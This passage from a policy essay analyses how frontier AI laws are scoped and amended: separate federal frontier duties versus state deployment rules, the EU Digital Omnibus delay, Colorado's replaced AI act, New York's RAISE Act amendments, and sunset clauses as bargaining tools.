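The best argument for a separate law is that some of the worst risks appear before anyone uses a model. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), by Charlotte Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, warned that companies might run their most capable systems internally for long periods while outsiders knew little about them. The Hugging Face break-in was a later example of harm from internal testing. Rules based on a product's intended use don't cover a model that isn't yet part of a product. Even the EU's model rules apply mainly to models that companies put on the market, so they are less suited to models kept in the laboratory.

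In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan went further and proposed regulating the largest AI companies themselves, with a trigger such as spending on AI research, because the danger comes from how a developer behaves across all its models and internal projects. Under a rule about the company, no one has to decide whether a particular test was development or use. The FRONTIER Act moves partly in this direction by adding a spending test to its computing threshold.

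The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) wants legislation soon because the older powers the government could try to use against a dangerous model may be legally doubtful and give the company no fair process. Congress didn't write those powers with frontier AI in mind. A short bill would meet the need for legislation faster than a comprehensive one.

State officials who want to keep their own powers often accept a separate federal role. According to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*, the National Governors Association said on 22 November that it wants the federal government to oversee national and international risks, and states to govern the use of AI in fields they already regulate. Doug Fiefia, the Utah legislator behind HB 286, told the December panel that he would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government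 and keep child safety, deepfakes and fraud with the states.

One argument against separation is that developers hold evidence that deployers lack. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the advocacy group that Brad Carson leads, argued in *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* (2026) that the split between development and deployment "breaks down under scrutiny." If a hiring system treats applicants unfairly, the employer sees only the system's decisions, while the developer has the training data and test records. ARI concludes that states can't protect workers, children or artists effectively if they can't regulate developers.

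Much of this is right, but ARI overstates how little others can do. It claims that deployers have no access to a model's weights, which is wrong when a developer publishes them. An employer can compare its decisions for different groups without seeing the training data, and a court can order a developer to produce records in a lawsuit. Product makers can also add filters, limit an agent's permissions or require human approval. These measures would prevent some of the possible mistakes in the ambulance example, though they don't repair a faulty model and users can sometimes get around them.

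Recent surveys support ARI on the shortage of information. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, from researchers at Stanford and elsewhere, scored major developers on disclosure. The average fell from 58 points out of 100 in 2024 to about 40, although the researchers had also changed the criteria. Disclosure about training data was among the weakest areas. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 agents and found that 25 of their makers published no internal safety test results. Most of the agents ran on models from a few large developers. An agent maker may assume that the model's developer has done the testing, but the developer can't test every product built on its model.

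The Future Society, a policy nonprofit, argued in *Ahead of the Curve* (2025) that the EU AI Act can govern AI agents only if model developers, system providers and deployers each do part of the work, because none of them controls all the risks.

State legislators fear that the industry will exploit the line itself. The 203 who signed the June letter predicted that it would use the preemption clause "in court to strike down state measures", Broadband Breakfast reports. The Future of Privacy Forum made the underlying point more neutrally, observing that many state laws put duties on developers and deployers together, or require documents before release about systems that employers will use later.

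The disagreement between these arguments is mostly about preemption. ARI objects to stopping the states from regulating development, but says that it often welcomes incremental federal progress, so someone can agree with it and still want Congress to pass frontier duties alone. If a federal frontier law leaves states free to act, it can omit hiring, watermarks and training data without doing much harm, because states can regulate them. If it blocks state action on every model, it needs to cover everything it blocks, which would make it broader than a frontier bill.

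A standalone law could also borrow the EU's most useful link without its system rules. The FRONTIER Act would send audit reports to the Under Secretary, the attorney general and any state attorneys general who ask to receive them. A health regulator investigating the ambulance agent isn't on that list. The June draft was stricter and would have barred every government body from regulating a company with information the company gave the federal AI standards center under its general duties. A short clause modeled on Article 75 could let a regulator with a specific investigation ask the Under Secretary for the model records it needs, with protection for trade secrets. The regulator could then find out whether the fault lay in A's model, and Congress wouldn't have to write rules for ambulances.

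## How are parts of an AI law delayed or rewritten after it passes?

Legislators can give each part of a law its own start date, exempt products already on sale, set an expiry date, or pass a second law that amends the first. They can therefore delay or change some parts of a law without changing the rest. In July 2026 the European Union postponed its rules on high-risk AI systems by up to 16 months but left its duties for general-purpose models unchanged. Colorado postponed its AI act and then replaced it before it took effect.

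### What happens if legislators do nothing

A staggered timetable starts the simpler duties first and gives companies and regulators longer to prepare for the harder ones. A grace period gives extra time, or sometimes a lasting exemption, to products that were on sale before a duty began. A sunset clause ends a provision on a set date unless the legislature renews it.

A future start date and a sunset clause differ mainly in what happens if legislators do nothing. A provision with a future start date takes effect unless its opponents win a vote to stop it, while a provision with a sunset clause expires unless its supporters win a vote to keep it.

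### The EU's timetable and the Digital Omnibus

The EU AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but lawmakers scheduled its duties to take effect in stages over the next three years. The table compares the original dates with those in the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the regulation that amended the act.

| Provision | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
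| First bans, such as on social scoring, and staff training in AI ("AI literacy") | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged, but the training duty is weaker |
| Duties on developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to fine those developers | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged for new systems; 2 December 2026 for systems already on sale |
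| High-risk uses listed in the act, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Ban on systems that make sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

The European Commission published its proposed changes to the AI Act on 19 November 2025, according to Osborne Clarke's *Changes made in the AI Act proposed by European Commission* (2026). The high-risk rules would have started some months after the Commission confirmed that technical standards and guidance were ready, with final deadlines in December 2027 and August 2028. Parliament and the Council dropped the link to the standards and made the deadlines fixed start dates.

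Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that negotiators had expected a deal in late April 2026 but still disagreed about the list of product safety laws in the AI Act's first annex. That list determines which products must meet the act's requirements directly. The final text moved machinery out of that group. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

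The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records Parliament's vote on 16 June, and the Council approved the text on 29 June. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) dates publication to 24 July. The regulation entered into force on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk rules would have started. So a company selling hiring software had to decide that spring whether to pay for compliance by August or count on a delay that wasn't yet law.

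Lawmakers also used the bill to make changes that had little to do with the timetable. They added the ban on sexual images, which the Commission hadn't proposed, after an outcry in early 2026 over images made with xAI's chatbot Grok. They gave the AI Office new powers over systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, including the power to inspect business premises and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. Under the amended training duty, companies must support their staff's knowledge of AI but no longer have to ensure that it is sufficient.

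### For and against the delay

The best argument for delay was that companies didn't have the support they needed. The European standards bodies had missed the Commission's April 2025 deadline for finishing the technical standards, and some governments had been slow to set up the authorities that would supervise high-risk systems. In the recitals, the opening paragraphs that explain the reasons for a law, the European Union concludes that keeping the August date would have raised costs without justification.

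Compliance was possible despite the missing standards, because the act itself lists what a high-risk system must do. But a small company would have had to interpret broad terms such as "appropriate" accuracy by itself, and authorities in different countries might have disagreed with its reading.

Opponents objected to reopening the act at all. In November 2025, 127 civil society groups and trade unions protested the Commission's wider package of digital proposals, calling it a historic rollback of rights. A delay also puts companies that prepared on time at a disadvantage, because competitors that waited saved the money. And if companies expect lobbying to delay deadlines, they have less reason to prepare for them.

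The text partly supports the opponents, because late standards can't explain why lawmakers weakened a training duty that had already applied for more than a year. The recitals give a separate reason, that a strict duty burdened smaller companies and didn't suit every kind of business. That may be true, but it shows that a bill meant to fix one problem can expand to address others.

The delay will also have effects after it ends. Under the act's grace period, the rules cover a high-risk system that was already on sale when they began only if its maker later changes the design significantly. Selling one unit before the deadline exempts later units of the same type and model. Suppose that in November 2027 a company starts selling a program that ranks job applicants. Under the original timetable, it would have had to comply from the first sale. Now it can sell the same design to private employers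 for years without meeting the high-risk requirements. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless of when they went on sale, and the Omnibus didn't move that date.

Postponing the duties that depended on missing standards was reasonable. Lawmakers could have limited the harm by keeping the old cut-off for the grace period, so that systems first sold after August 2026 would still have had to comply once the rules began.

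### Were the model rules ever at risk?

The model rules were at greater risk of delay before the Omnibus than during it. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission to pause both the model duties and the high-risk duties for two years. The Commission refused, and the model duties began that August.

The Commission's proposal did not change those duties or their dates. None of the adopted regulation's 43 amendments to the AI Act changes the articles on classifying models, developers' duties or fines. The closest one concerns how the Commission assesses codes of practice. The Commission's power to fine model developers began on 2 August 2026 as planned.

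No rule guaranteed that result. The proposal's title named two regulations to amend, and the final title names three because negotiators added the machinery law. Lawmakers also added a new ban, and they could have tried to add a pause for models too.

Several things made that unlikely. The model duties didn't depend on the late standards, because developers already had a code of practice, which most of the large ones had signed. The Commission enforces the model rules itself, so it didn't have to wait for 27 governments to set up authorities. If negotiations had failed, the high-risk rules would have started in August, so people who wanted a delay would have risked losing it by holding up the bill to attack the model rules.

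### Colorado's act never took effect

Colorado passed the first broad state law on AI discrimination in May 2024. It covered systems that help decide matters such as jobs, loans and housing. It would have required developers and the businesses using their systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and most of those businesses to assess the systems' effects. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations and asked legislators to improve it before it was due to take effect on 1 February 2026.

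A bill to amend the act failed in May 2025, near the end of the legislature's regular session. Polis called a special session that August, mainly to deal with a budget gap, and legislators tried again. Technology companies, consumer groups and the act's sponsors couldn't agree on how to divide responsibility between developers and the businesses using their systems. The sponsors dropped their proposed changes, and the legislature only moved the start date, to 30 June 2026.

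That date fell after the next regular session, which ran from January to May, so legislators had one more chance to reach a deal. In April 2026 xAI sued over the act, with the Justice Department's support. In May the legislature replaced it with a narrower law, due to take effect in January 2027, that mainly requires notices and explanations for people affected by automated decisions.

Postponing Colorado's act removed the pressure that might have forced a compromise, until the new date brought it back. The delay also gave opponents five more months, during which xAI sued. The final law was weaker than the one legislators first passed, though delay doesn't always favor opponents. The act regulated only one subject, so bundling can't explain why it was so hard to repair.

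### New York settled its changes before signing

New York's governor can sign or veto an ordinary bill but can't edit it. Governors therefore often sign a bill in exchange for legislators' promise to pass agreed changes, called a chapter amendment, early the next year. The promise isn't legally binding, but legislators usually keep it because they will need the governor's signature on other bills.

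Kathy Hochul used this method for the RAISE Act. She signed it in December 2025, and the amending act became law the following March.

| Subject | Bill passed in June 2025 | After the amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Developers with the main duties | Those that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models | Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue |
| Releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Banned | No ban |
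| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Supervision | Attorney general | Attorney general, plus a new office in the Department of Financial Services that can make rules |

The amendments cut the penalties by 90% but also strengthened the bill in some ways. They created a specialist office, which can add detail to the law without another act. As Future of Privacy Forum notes, large developers must also keep their ownership and business information up to date with the state, a duty that the June 2026 federal draft doesn't include.

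New York amended its law about three months after the signing, while Colorado took two years to replace its own. Governor Hochul could veto the whole bill, so New York legislators had a strong reason to settle the terms before she signed it. In Colorado, Governor Polis gave up that advantage by signing first and asking for changes later. New York's method is less open, because the governor and legislative leaders negotiate in private and members then vote on a finished deal.

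### Expiry dates as bargaining chips

The main trade in the Great American AI Act draft was federal oversight in exchange for a ban on state laws about AI development. Under the June text from the U.S. House of Representatives, the ban would have expired three years after enactment unless Congress renewed it, as would the requirements for safety frameworks, incident reports, and licensed audits. This would have set up another round of bargaining. The Commerce Secretary's power to write rules for the frameworks and reports would have expired on the same terms, but whistleblower protection had no expiry date.

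The earlier example of a safety bloc and an industry bloc shows why the pairing matters. The safety bloc valued the audits and incident reports at a combined +4 and the ban on state rules at −2. The industry bloc valued the audits and reports at −3 and the ban at +4. The table gives each bloc's position if Congress does nothing when the three years end.

| What expires | Safety bloc | Industry bloc |
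|---|---|---|
| Duties and ban | 0 | 0 |
| Ban only | +4 | −3 |
| Duties only | −2 | +4 |
| Nothing | +2 | +1 |

Renewing everything would give the safety bloc +2 and the industry bloc +1. If both halves expire, each bloc is better off renewing than walking away, so neither can easily dictate terms. If only the ban expires, renewing it would drop the safety bloc from +4 to +2, so that bloc would demand something more in return. If only the duties expire, the industry bloc would be the one able to demand more.

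These scores could change in three years. Companies that had already built their compliance systems might mind the audits less. A serious accident could make voters want stricter rules, and a quiet period could make the existing ones seem unnecessary.

The draft paired the ban on state laws with duties for developers, but nothing made the ban depend on those duties. Each section had its own expiry sentence, so Congress could have renewed the ban alone in a spending bill, leaving the safety bloc at −2. The ban would also have applied from enactment, while developers would have had up to a year to hire their first auditor. Industry would have had three years of protection from state laws in return for perhaps two years of audits, or less if the government was slow to license the auditors.

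Temporary federal preemption of state law has mostly become permanent. In 1996 Congress barred states from regulating several parts of credit reporting until 2004. Lenders' request to keep the ban gave consumer groups bargaining power, and the 2003 law that made it permanent also gave people free annual credit reports and new protection against identity theft. In 1998 Congress banned new state taxes on internet access for three years, then extended the ban repeatedly and made it permanent in 2016. State officials therefore have reason to doubt that a three-year ban on AI laws would end on schedule, though the credit law suggests they could win concessions in exchange for an extension.

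An expiry date can also end a provision that most members of Congress support. The 2015 law on sharing information about cyber threats lapsed on 30 September 2025 amid a government shutdown and one senator's objections. Congress revived it in November for less than three months. Audit requirements for frontier models could lapse in the same way over an unrelated dispute, and developers would have little reason to invest in an audit system that might not last.

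The FRONTIER Act doesn't keep the paired expiry. In the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives, the preemption clause has no end date, and neither do the duties to publish frameworks, report incidents and undergo yearly compliance audits. Emergency orders against dangerous models expire, but the power to issue them doesn't. This matches the last row of the example's table, where both blocs keep their gains until someone wins a vote to change the law. Industry would never have to make concessions to renew preemption. The safety bloc would never have to defend the duties at renewal, but it couldn't use the expiry of preemption to bargain for stronger ones.

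That makes the original terms more important. It also gives states a good reason to prefer the floor preemption in Trahan's November outline, since a state that can already set stricter rules has much less need for an expiry date.

### Is one large act harder to repair than several small ones?

A large act comes up for amendment more often than a small one, because a problem in any part is a reason to reopen it. Suppose each part of a law has a 10% chance of needing repair in a given year, independently of the others. A law that deals only with frontier models would come up for amendment in 10% of years. If the frontier-model rules share an act with seven other parts, the chance that at least one part needs repair is 1 − 0.9^8, or about 57%. The frontier-model rules would then be open to amendment almost six times as often, usually because of a problem in another part of the act.

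More frequent amendment can be useful if the frontier-model duties also need fixing, because sponsors can add those fixes to a bill already under consideration. EU lawmakers could have updated the act's aging computing threshold this way in 2026 but didn't, perhaps because a dispute over models would have endangered the delay that many of them wanted by August.

A large act also gives negotiators more to trade. The Omnibus softened some duties and postponed others but added bans and enforcement powers, and it became law just over eight months after it was proposed. With separate laws on products, models and banned uses, the EU would have needed several amending bills, and some might have been delayed for years. But the argument over product safety laws held up every other change in the bill, including the new ban on sexual images.

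Reopening a small act puts fewer provisions at risk, but small acts aren't always quicker to change. Whether one gets fixed depends mostly on who wants the fix and what happens if it fails, as Colorado and New York showed. Small acts can also become inconsistent with each other. If one law changes its definition of "frontier model" and another doesn't, developers face multiple tests, which a single bill was supposed to prevent.

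The most useful way to protect frontier duties inside a large act is to keep them separate, so that lawmakers can change the rest of the act without changing them. The EU's model rules have their own chapter, start dates and enforcer, so lawmakers could postpone the high-risk rules without touching them. The duties in the FRONTIER Act are partly separate too, because the bill sorts developers into tiers. Every frontier developer must report incidents, only those above set revenue and spending thresholds must publish frameworks and undergo compliance audits, and only the largest need licensed assessors. A later Congress could raise the thresholds to exempt some developers from audits, and they would still have to report incidents. But they would no longer have to publish a framework, because that duty depends on the same thresholds as the audits.
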